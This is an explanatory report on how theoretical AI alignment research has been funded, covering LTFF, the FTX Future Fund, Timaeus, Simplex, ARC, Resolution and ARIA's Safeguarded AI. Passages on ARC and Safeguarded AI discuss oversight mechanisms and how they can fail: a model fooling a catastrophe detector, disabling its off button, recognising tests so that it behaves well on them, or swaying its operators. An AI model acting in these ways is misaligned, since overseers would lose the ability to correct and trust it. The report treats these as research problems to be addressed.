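These twelve grants total about $504,000, or 4% of the $13.0 million that LTFF recommended over the period. Wentworth and Kosoy received more than half of the $504,000, and the other ten grants average about $22,000. A broader definition of conceptual research might also include the $280,200 that LTFF gave to PIBBSS, the programme for researchers from other disciplines, or the $10,000 for a retreat on decision theory.

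Malyasova's grant paid for her to study infra-Bayesianism, the part of Kosoy's agenda that extends probability theory to reasoners who can't describe the world precisely enough to choose a single set of probabilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with its own small fund, paid £9,600 for a three-month project to summarise the theory. Such grants are a sensible response to Habryka's difficulty, because a good summary could let future grantmakers judge the work for themselves.

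### Turner's move towards experiments

LTFF kept funding Alexander Turner as he moved from theory into experiments. After the thesis grant, it gave him $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI designs would seek power over their environment, another $30,000 in 2021 to formalise the problem of avoiding unwanted side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship at CHAI.

In 2023 LTFF gave $115,411 to a team led by Turner for work on steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. It then approved $220,000 for Turner to spend a year studying the internals of trained networks and developing shard theory, an account of how rewards during training shape a system's values.

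Habryka disagreed with the direction of most of this research, both theoretical and experimental. He still thought the grants were probably among LTFF's best in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from approaches he considered unpromising. He wrote that it was more important to reward work that showed him to be partly wrong than work whose effects he was already sure of.

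The later grants were much larger, but their size is only weak evidence that LTFF preferred experiments. Turner was more senior by then, one of the grants paid a whole team, and the other covered a full year's income. Habryka's rule of thumb was to pay 30% less than industry would, which still meant a large stipend for anyone a technology company might hire. By that standard, the $180,000 Wentworth received for theory was comparable.

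### Less money and more applicants

LTFF grew quickly before 2022. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, and from January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out about $760,000 a month. Not counting applications it rejected without a full evaluation, LTFF accepted 54% in the second half of 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *December 2021*) and 50.0% from January 2022 to April 2023. With the quick rejections included, the rate for the later period was 37.4%.

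From May 2023 to March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $5.36 million, about $490,000 a month, and accepted 19.3% of applications. This acceptance rate was well below earlier rates, however it is calculated.

Part of the reason was that LTFF received more applications, with the monthly average rising from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. LTFF also raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because the whole field had less money after FTX failed. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the grants LTFF had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. By 3 July 2023, LTFF had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the standard.

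The managers gave financial reasons for these cuts and did not mention losing interest in theory. LTFF was not fully independent of the larger funders. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of LTFF's money in 2022, and LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn had given LTFF $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Some of Open Philanthropy's money therefore reached agent foundations researchers through LTFF's managers, who made their own decisions, after Open Philanthropy had apparently stopped funding MIRI.

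In 2023 LTFF set out to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. After that, LTFF expected its standard for approving grants to depend more on how much individuals gave.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022 and spent much faster. By the end of June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). Nick Beckstead had earlier handled MIRI's case at Open Philanthropy.

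The Future Fund's largest publicly described award for alignment theory was $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to support him, his students and his collaborators. Levine applied through an open call, which gave applicants three weeks to apply. The Future Fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 proposals. Levine's award was nearly a third of the $5 million that the Future Fund awarded for AI through the open call, and almost three times the total of LTFF's twelve grants in the table.

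The Future Fund also gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. This could have suited agent foundations well, since one regrantor who understood a proposal could get it funded. By mid-June regrantors had made 60 AI grants worth $11 million, but $5 million of that went to one project, a research assistant that the nonprofit Ought was building from language models. Beckstead and colleagues described no regrants for agent foundations. The closest was $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research, which could have been conceptual or empirical.

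Regrantors also had some reason to avoid slow theoretical projects, because part of their pay depended on whether the Future Fund later funded the projects they had started. A project with a working prototype after six months would probably have had a better chance than one whose researchers were still looking for the right definition. However, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so the early results are weak evidence of what they would have chosen in a longer trial.

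*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the Future Fund's AI safety funding at $30 million, including $6 million for the safety of large language models. Levine's award was about 5% of the total.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to the bankruptcy institute ABI (2023). Some researchers never received the money they were promised. Others feared having to return money they had already received. A lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that nobody yet knew how hard the bankruptcy trustee would pursue the smaller sums. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX*.

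It is unclear how much of Levine's $1.5 million FTX award reached Cornell. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records a separate grant of $342,645 for his alignment research. If Open Philanthropy meant this grant to replace the FTX award, it replaced less than a quarter of it.

Regranting continued after FTX collapsed. By mid-2023, Manifold Markets, a forecasting company that had received $200,000 from LTFF and $1 million through an FTX regrantor, was running its own regranting experiments.

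### Where an individual theorist could apply in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced its closure in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that many other funders had entered the field since 2017. It also says that some of the grants they were most excited about, including grants to individuals, had been legally complicated for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. This legal reason matters more to theorists than the others because many agent foundations researchers work alone, so grants to them raise the same problem.

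LTFF's managers were to give up to three-quarters of the remaining money to projects they chose, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new process started by Habryka. The rest would help start the Transformative AI Fund, which reported about $1 million in initial funding. If all of that came from LTFF, then LTFF had roughly $4 million to divide.

Lightcone Commons accepts applications from individuals and planned to award $15 million to $25 million in its first round. It uses the S-Process, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Its funders include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's money could therefore fund agent foundations research again, but only if he defers to an evaluator who values that research.

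The Transformative AI Fund also accepts applications from individuals, and technical AI safety is part of its main focus. It typically gives less than $150,000 and aims to support new people, organisations or projects. A theorist in the sixth year of the same research programme may therefore struggle to qualify, even if the programme still needs only one salary.

### What small grants can and can't do for slow research

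Small grants let a funder support work that it does not fully understand. A mistake costs only tens of thousands of dollars, so one manager can decide based on good references. Such grants gave several newcomers three to six months to find out whether they could do agent foundations research, and let Kosoy continue an agenda that few people could follow.

Adam Gleave, another LTFF manager, thought it was hard to be productive in isolation, so he applied a high standard to requests to fund long periods of solo work. He still recommended $60,000 for adamShimi, who wanted to spend a year trying to define goal-directedness formally. adamShimi had a PhD in theoretical computer science, and Evan Hubinger of MIRI was advising him for about an hour a week. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everyone accepted, but thought the attempt would reveal hidden assumptions.

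An hour of advice a week is much less than a colleague in the same office can offer. Most LTFF grants were too small to fund a research group, whereas Levine's award would have paid for students and collaborators. Researchers on stipends also pay for their own health insurance and payroll taxes. Habryka thought self-employed people should receive 20% to 40% more for this reason, but after FTX collapsed he wondered whether LTFF should reduce its stipends.

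Renewals are a bigger problem for theorists than for experimenters. LTFF took a median of 29 days to answer applications in 2022 and early 2023, so someone with a six-month stipend had to reapply by about the fifth month to avoid a gap. An experimenter can often show a first result by then. A theorist may have only some failed definitions, or a partial result that looks unimpressive alone. In 2016, reviewers saw two of the MIRI papers that led to logical induction as unimpressive partial results. A grantmaker who had seen only those papers might well have declined to renew the grant.

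At times, LTFF could not make longer grants. In February 2025, a commenter on an announcement by the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) quoted the fund's application page, which ruled out any grant ending after 31 August 2025. A new grantee could therefore count on less than seven months of funding.

Kosoy had the best terms of any theorist in the table. Two funders split her pay for two years, so if either had failed, she would still have had half her stipend. Levine had been promised far more money, but all of it by a fund that depended on one company.

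## Which theoretical agendas stayed fundable by studying neural networks?

Three theoretical agendas tied to neural networks found institutional backing after 2020, while many agent foundations researchers lived on short-term stipends. They were singular learning theory at the nonprofit Timaeus, computational mechanics at Simplex, and heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The largest sum came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving awarded up to $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute had formed. The maximum award is about eleven times Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI, though only part of it will pay for mathematics.

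### Singular learning theory

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. Many settings of the parameters can reach the same low loss. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed before the rise of language models, offers a way to study inductive biases by working out which of these settings a learner will favour.

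The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Start from a setting where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within some small amount ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where *c* is a constant. (Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor.) A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, because there are many ways to change the parameters at almost no cost.

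Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is *w*². The loss is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the two lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100, to 0.0002, but the second by only a factor of 10, to 0.02.

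λ doesn't measure how steep the loss is. With a loss of 100*w*², the interval is ten times narrower than with *w*², but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions add up, and a parameter with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. Ten parameters with quadratic terms therefore give λ = 5, however many unused parameters the model also has. Doubling λ gives a rough count of the parameters that a solution really uses.

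λ helps determine which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner spreads probability over all the settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. After *n* data points, a setting's weight is proportional to e^(−*n* × loss). In a neighbourhood whose best setting has loss *L*, only settings within about 1/*n* of *L* still matter much, and their volume is about *n*^(−λ). The total weight of the neighbourhood is therefore about e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives an approximation to what Watanabe calls the free energy:

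$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 20, while solution B has a slightly lower loss of 0.49 but is more complicated, with λ = 30. After 1,000 data points, the free energies are about 638 for A and 697 for B, so almost all the probability is near A. After 10,000, they are about 5,184 and 5,176, and B is roughly 2,700 times as probable as A. B overtakes A at around 9,100 data points, so gradually adding data can produce a sudden switch from a simple solution to a more complicated one.

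### Finding stages in a transformer's training

Engineers train language models by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, so there was no guarantee that λ would mean anything for a real network. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, one of its main uncertainties was whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale and whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models.

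*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried this on two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. At many points during its training, the researchers estimated λ by taking short random walks from the current parameters. The walks favoured low loss and stayed close to the start. If the loss rose only a little on average, many nearby parameter settings were almost as good, so λ was low.

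They then divided the training into five stages using plateaus, moments when λ briefly stopped rising or falling. To check whether these stages were meaningful, they compared them with separate measurements of what the model could do and how its parts behaved.

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which word tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use word positions and learned common short phrases |
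| 6,500–8,500 | Parts of the first layer began to look back at the previous word |
| 8,500–17,000 | Parts of the second layer learned to continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, the model developed an induction circuit. If "Marta Okonkwo" appears early in a text, a model with this circuit can predict "Okonkwo" the next time "Marta" appears, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

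The match is good evidence that λ can detect real changes inside a network even when no one knows in advance what to look for. Similar stages appeared when the researchers retrained the model from different random starting points. But the word "Drives" in the title overstates what the experiment showed, since Hoogland and colleagues left for future work the question of whether changes in λ cause changes in the model.

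The theory also fits the experiment imperfectly. λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, but in the standard account it rises, as in the example with A and B. Strictly, λ is defined only at a local minimum, which a partly trained network has not reached. The estimates were stable anyway, and why is still an open problem.

Computing time was another worry. Estimating λ over the whole training run took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for a model far smaller than any commercial one. In a progress report listed on the Alignment Forum's *Daniel Murfet* page, Timaeus said that in 2024 it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) made the measurements finer by defining versions of λ that can follow a single attention head, one of the components that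 let a transformer look back at earlier words.

Timaeus published a paper on stages in reinforcement learning in January 2026, according to its *Latest News*. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Systems trained this way resemble the agents that worry alignment researchers more closely than text predictors do.

### How Timaeus became part of a $160 million organisation

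Timaeus started with little money. Manifund, a website through which donors and regrantors fund projects, supported its early research. In a later Manifund request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus sought enough to extend its runway from six months to about a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $343,000 for Timaeus in 2024.

Open Philanthropy followed in 2025 with two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000. It wrote in a grant description, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, that Timaeus wanted to understand how training data and network design determine a model's behaviour in new situations, and that this could lead to valuable applications in alignment. Open Philanthropy had asked theorists for work on this subject in its call for proposals that year.

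Clark (2026) reported in the June newsletter *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute's alignment team had started a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. The founders included Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. They planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

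Coefficient Giving was at first the only funder of Resolution, the new organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, which the job site Simplify dates to 9 July 2026, Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The base alone is about 70 times what Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus in 2025.

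Singular learning theory will get only some of this funding. Resolution plans a portfolio that includes scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do). It is hiring engineers and experimenters as well as theorists, and expects to spend heavily on AI systems that help with the research.

That last expense is part of Resolution's case for funding theory. Language models, which had drawn researchers away from theorems after 2020, could by 2026 do some original mathematics and run experiments unattended, but they could also produce a lot of work that only looked like progress. Resolution argues that a project that alternates between theory and experiment has two different ways to catch false progress.

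### Computational mechanics

Simplex's founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, also applied existing mathematics to neural networks. They used computational mechanics, a branch of physics about predicting random processes, to study what a network must represent internally to predict text well. They explained their work in a podcast interview, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024).

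Suppose a machine with two hidden states prints a string of As and Bs. In state 1 it prints A 80% of the time, and in state 2 only 20% of the time. After each letter, there is a 10% chance that it switches state. An observer who sees only the letters starts out thinking the two states equally likely. After an A, they should raise the probability of state 1 to 80%, then lower it to 74% to allow for a possible switch before the next letter. After the same two steps, another A would take it to 84%, while a B would take it to 43%.

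These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they summarise everything in the earlier letters that helps predict later ones. With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. A corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance.

Shai and Riechers used a three-state process called Mess3, which generates strings such as ABABCAB. An observer's belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new letter moves every possible belief to a new point, in effect copying the triangle into a smaller region inside itself, and the next letter makes still smaller copies inside those. After long strings, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

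Simplex (2025) predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next letter would contain this fractal. The prediction was bold because the training data included only letters. The fractal comes from updating beliefs about the machine, a process that can be much more complicated than the machine itself.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3 strings and recorded its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at every position in every input. The paper then looked for a flat, two-dimensional slice of this activity that matched the triangle. The points in that slice closely resembled the predicted fractal, and a closer match went with better predictions.

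The resemblance is unlikely to be an accident, because the pattern is so intricate and is linked to the model's accuracy. Some of it might still have come from the researchers' choice of slice. The prediction was also specific enough to be proved wrong, which is unusual for alignment theory.

A belief state can hold more information than is needed to predict the next symbol. Suppose a source prints two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor has to remember it to get the third right. Shai (2024) reported in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* that the belief states found in transformers contain information about the whole future, not only the next step. Simplex's founders added in their Manifund funding application that, on data with this kind of rule, the early layers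 keep distinctions that matter only for later symbols, while the final layers lose them.

A machine learning conference paper described on Simplex's website refined the theory. An ideal observer updates one letter at a time, whereas a transformer processes many positions at once. The researchers found that transformers perform a form of Bayesian updating, but their architecture constrains it and changes the resulting shapes.

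All of this depends on knowing the hidden process. Nobody can write down the process that generated the internet's text, so nobody can draw the corresponding shape and check for it in a commercial model. Simplex has proposed a more immediate use, testing the tools that other researchers use to interpret networks. When a network is trained on data from a known process, researchers know what it should contain and can check whether a tool finds it.

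Simplex's main known funder is Astera, a private funder of scientific research that is not one of the large AI safety grantmakers. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) describes Simplex as an Astera grantee. Astera's *Paul Riechers* page lists him as Simplex co-lead under Obelisk, so Astera may treat Simplex partly as a team of its own. The size of Astera's support is unclear.

### Heuristic arguments

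Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers, founded ARC in 2021. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalled ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract for an AI safety organisation.

ARC wants to estimate how a network will behave by analysing its structure instead of running it many times. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) sets out the starting point, which is to assume, as mathematicians already do informally, that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they are related. An estimate made this way isn't a proof, and a new argument can change it.

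In Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* (2025), the researchers imagine an AI system connected to a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. Suppose that an analysis of the detector shows that it raises a flag only when three conditions hold together, and that each condition holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

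Sampling would take about 10^18 random inputs to find a single case, while someone who knew the structure could estimate how often each condition holds from only about a million.

If a researcher notices that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to 10^(−12), a million times higher than before. A researcher who missed the connection would badly underestimate the danger. The quality of a heuristic estimate therefore depends on finding the relationships that matter, and most of ARC's work is about how to find and describe them.

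*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed a test of whether an estimator uses the information it has. The estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates will usually be too low, those estimates should already have been higher.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC set a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation of its structure, not much larger than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined but uses to mean roughly that the estimate should follow from the network's structure, not from the pattern of results on a few inputs.

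Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 on each of 1,000 inputs, and there is a simple argument that half of the outputs should be 1. A researcher checks 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would put the share of 1s at 100%. A mechanistic algorithm counts the 100 known results but, without a structural reason to extend the pattern to the other 900, still uses the estimate of half for those. Its overall estimate is (100 + 450) / 1,000, or 55%.

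On its own, the cautious answer looks worse. ARC is betting that a regularity this striking always has an explanation, and that an algorithm given the explanation will return the right figure. The caution could be an advantage for safety, because anyone who assumed the tests were representative would wrongly trust a model that behaves well on every test input because it recognises the tests.

ARC requires the same explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. Otherwise, the "explanation" could simply state the network's average output, and the algorithm could copy it. People don't need to be able to understand the explanation, which could be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

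A usable method would also have to find the explanation, which ARC hopes to build alongside the network during training. If that took as long as the training, it would double the computation required, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center's most complete result so far is *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), which covers simple networks with random parameters. Without running the network, its algorithm approximates the spread of values in each layer with bell curves, tracks the largest departures from them, and passes this description from layer to layer. The approximation works because each unit in a wide random network adds up many nearly independent contributions.

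For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while ARC's algorithm needs time proportional to *n*/ε². In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's algorithm was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, over a range of seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

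ARC's algorithm did even better on rare events. It sometimes estimated probabilities of one in 100 million to within 30%, using about as much computation as a million samples would take.

Deployed networks, however, are trained rather than random. Training creates the kinds of dependence that the algorithm ignores, and ARC expects that extending the algorithm to trained networks will be much harder. The algorithm also gets worse as networks get deeper, and it often took longer than sampling because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC offers outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving it.

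Christiano, who had left ARC to advise governments, returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is sooner than funders could learn this about most conceptual agendas.

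### Who paid for ARC

ARC's known general support came from three of the funders described earlier. The table leaves out the $3.2 million SFF gave specifically to ARC's testing team in 2023.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000, later returned |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years |
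| Late 2022 | SFF | $2,179,000 |
| 2024 | SFF | $197,000 |

ARC had spent little of its FTX grant when FTX collapsed. In *Funding from FTX*, it wrote that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that other supporters were happy to replace it. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. Open Philanthropy awarded ARC the same amount in the month of the collapse. This may have been a replacement, but Open Philanthropy described it only as support for ARC's research.

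The four grants that ARC kept total about $3.9 million, but the 2022 grants also supported its testing team, now called METR. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center*, a page from a company that compiles grant data, lists a transfer of $4,553,935 from ARC to METR. That is more than ARC received in those four grants, and the sums are a poor guide to what donors spent on heuristic arguments. It is also unclear who has funded most of ARC's theoretical work since 2024.

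### Natural latents and Kosoy's agenda

John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy also found funders for their theories, but mostly in smaller amounts and without having to show results on networks.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have turned Wentworth's hypothesis about shared concepts into a more exact idea, the natural latent. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and shows half the results to one person and the other half to someone else. Each person can estimate the coin's bias, and their estimates will be close. Once they know the bias, neither half of the results helps to predict the other. A natural latent is a summary, like the coin's bias, that people can work out from separate parts of the evidence and that accounts for everything the parts have in common.

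Researchers could look for natural latents inside trained networks, much as Simplex looks for belief states. The Long-Term Future Fund's first grant to Wentworth was for tools to test his hypothesis, so the prospect of experiments may have helped him a little in getting funded. The grants already described from that fund and SFF gave Wentworth and Lorell a total of about $703,000 between 2021 and 2025.

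Kosoy fits the pattern less well because her theorems concern idealised agents. Her two Long-Term Future Fund grants and SFF's 2025 recommendation for her Computational Rational Agents Laboratory total at least $340,000, not counting MIRI's share of her stipend.

These totals are well below what Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus in a single year. But Wentworth and Kosoy mostly needed salaries for one or two people, while Timaeus had to pay for a staff and computing, so the gap can't all be due to a preference for work on neural networks.

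### Did contact with networks win the money?

Open Philanthropy probably came close to requiring that theoretical work connect to real systems. It explained its first grant to ARC by noting that ARC wanted strategies that industry could adopt today and scale to future machine learning systems, and it gave nearly the same reason for the second. Its reason for funding Timaeus also concerned how actual models behave after training. It didn't give a theorem as a reason for any of these grants. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted MIRI's agenda largely because they couldn't see how it would affect systems built with deep learning.

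For ARC, at least, the prospect of connecting its theory to neural networks seems to have been enough to attract funding. Open Philanthropy made its first grant before ARC had published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and ARC's best result four years later still applies only to untrained networks. Christiano's reputation is a likely reason for Open Philanthropy's patience. He had advised the funder for years, and few theorists are so well known to a funder.

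Timaeus is a better test because it began with much less standing. It measured λ in small language models and then in larger ones before receiving its first large grants. This order is consistent with the experiments having led to the funding. However, Open Philanthropy was also hiring technical grantmakers and making more grants of every kind at the time, so a promising theory group might have done better in 2025 than in 2023 even without new results.

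Experimental results alone can't explain the jump to $160 million in 2026. Resolution also had Irving and other researchers from the AI Security Institute, a plan to automate much of the work, and a funder with far more to spend than before. Murfet's mathematics had its best chance of large-scale funding as part of Resolution. A theorist working alone, even on neural networks, couldn't offer most of these advantages.

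### Questions about goals and agency

The three agendas address only part of what agent foundations researchers wanted to understand. λ can show that a network has found a simpler or more complicated solution, but not what the network is trying to achieve, if anything. Resolution similarly argues that Timaeus's work might show when to intervene in training to change a model's behaviour, but can't determine what that behaviour should be.

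Simplex's work on belief states is about prediction, whereas MIRI wanted to understand agents that are part of the world they reason about. A transformer trained on Mess3 never affects the process that generates the letters it predicts.

ARC's work comes closer to addressing whether a system would resist correction. If its plan worked, a developer could estimate the probability that a model would disable its off button without ever seeing it do so. The developer might not need a theory of goals, because only the behaviour matters. But ARC's example assumes a detector that can recognise a catastrophe, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. Someone also has to decide what counts as resisting correction. If a system influences what its operators want instead of disobeying them, it is hard to decide whether that counts without some account of what it means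 for an agent to have a goal.

Resolution hasn't ruled out paying for such an account. Its list of promising areas includes agent foundations, under the heading of game theory. Resolution also has a small budget for regrants to outside researchers. Its first research divisions will cover only some of the listed areas, depending on which research directors it can hire.

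## How has the UK's ARIA funded mathematical safety research?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to let an AI system act in the world only after a checker had accepted a proof that the system was safe enough. ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine learning strand and half of its applications work, but has kept funding the mathematics. Most of that mathematics comes from established parts of computer science, and very little is agent foundations.

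### The original design

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought tests could not provide enough assurance about a powerful AI system. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) pointed out that testers can try only a finite set of questions, while users may phrase theirs differently or connect the system to other software. He wanted a limit on the chance of harm that would hold in every plausible situation.

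Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described the three components of such a guarantee:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

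Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. He wanted existing AI models to do most of the work of writing the world model, training a controller for the task, and searching for the proof. People would review the world model and the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, because an invalid proof would fail the check.

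In his example of a specification, the AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

$$P(\text{harm with the controller, but none if it had done nothing}) < 10^{-4}$$

### A worked example: a battery on the electricity grid

Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as one application, since supply must constantly match demand. Suppose an AI controller manages a large battery that covers a town's shortfalls. The charge rises or falls by one unit every half-hour, and the town loses power if the charge reaches zero. Engineers use weather records, demand data and the physics of the network to build a world model, in which the controller keeps the chance of a fall at or below 20% each half-hour. The battery starts the day with 7 units and is too big to fill up before midnight. The specification requires the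 chance of a blackout that day to be below 1 in 10,000.

The AI offers a proof based on a risk score. When the battery holds *n* units, the score is (1/4)^*n*, so it equals 1 when the battery is empty. If the chance of a fall is exactly 20%, the average score half an hour later is

$$0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n+1} + 0.2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n-1} = (0.2 + 0.8)\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n} = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n}$$

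which is the same as before. If the chance of a fall is lower, the average score goes down. By a standard theorem, a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has a chance of reaching 1 no greater than its starting value. Here the starting value is (1/4)^7, or about 1 in 16,000, so the gatekeeper approves the controller. With only 6 units at the start, the same proof would give a limit of about 1 in 4,000, and the gatekeeper would reject it.

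The checker only has to confirm a short calculation. Finding a suitable score for a real grid, with thousands of lines and generators, would be much harder, and Dalrymple wanted AI to do this kind of search. The engineers also don't need to know the exact chance of a fall, because the proof covers every value from 0 to 20%.

Dalrymple also wanted safeguards to operate while the system was running. A monitor would compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm if they disagreed. In one design he cited, before every action a verifier checks that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

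ARIA funded a University of Oxford project to develop safeguards for groups of AI controllers that learn by trial and error to coordinate flexible supply and demand across Great Britain's electricity grid (University of Oxford, 2025). Its leaders, Professor Morstyn and Jakob Foerster, wanted grid operators to be confident enough to use such systems.

### Why Dalrymple wanted international agreement

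Dalrymple hoped that a few successful demonstrations would persuade rival AI developers to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. He illustrated this with a game in which two rivals each choose between guaranteed AI and mainstream AI. The table gives one player's expected payoff, where winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1 and an accident is worth 0.

| | Rival chooses guaranteed AI | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
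|---|---|---|
| Player chooses guaranteed AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by making the same choice as the other, so guaranteed AI is a stable choice for both, but only if each expects the other to choose it too. An international scientific consensus that gatekeepers worked could have created that expectation.

The result depends on Dalrymple's assumptions. He assumed a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with guaranteed AI. He chose 50% as the least confident estimate possible, not as a forecast. He also assumed that the players would have to hold back for ten years, and that guaranteed AI would earn about 17% of what unrestricted AI could over that time. The table shows what a successful programme might make possible, but it is not evidence that the programme would succeed.

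### How ARIA planned to spend the £59 million

ARIA divided the programme into strands and ran a separate competition for each. The sums below come from its calls for proposals and from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), which advertised the software strand.

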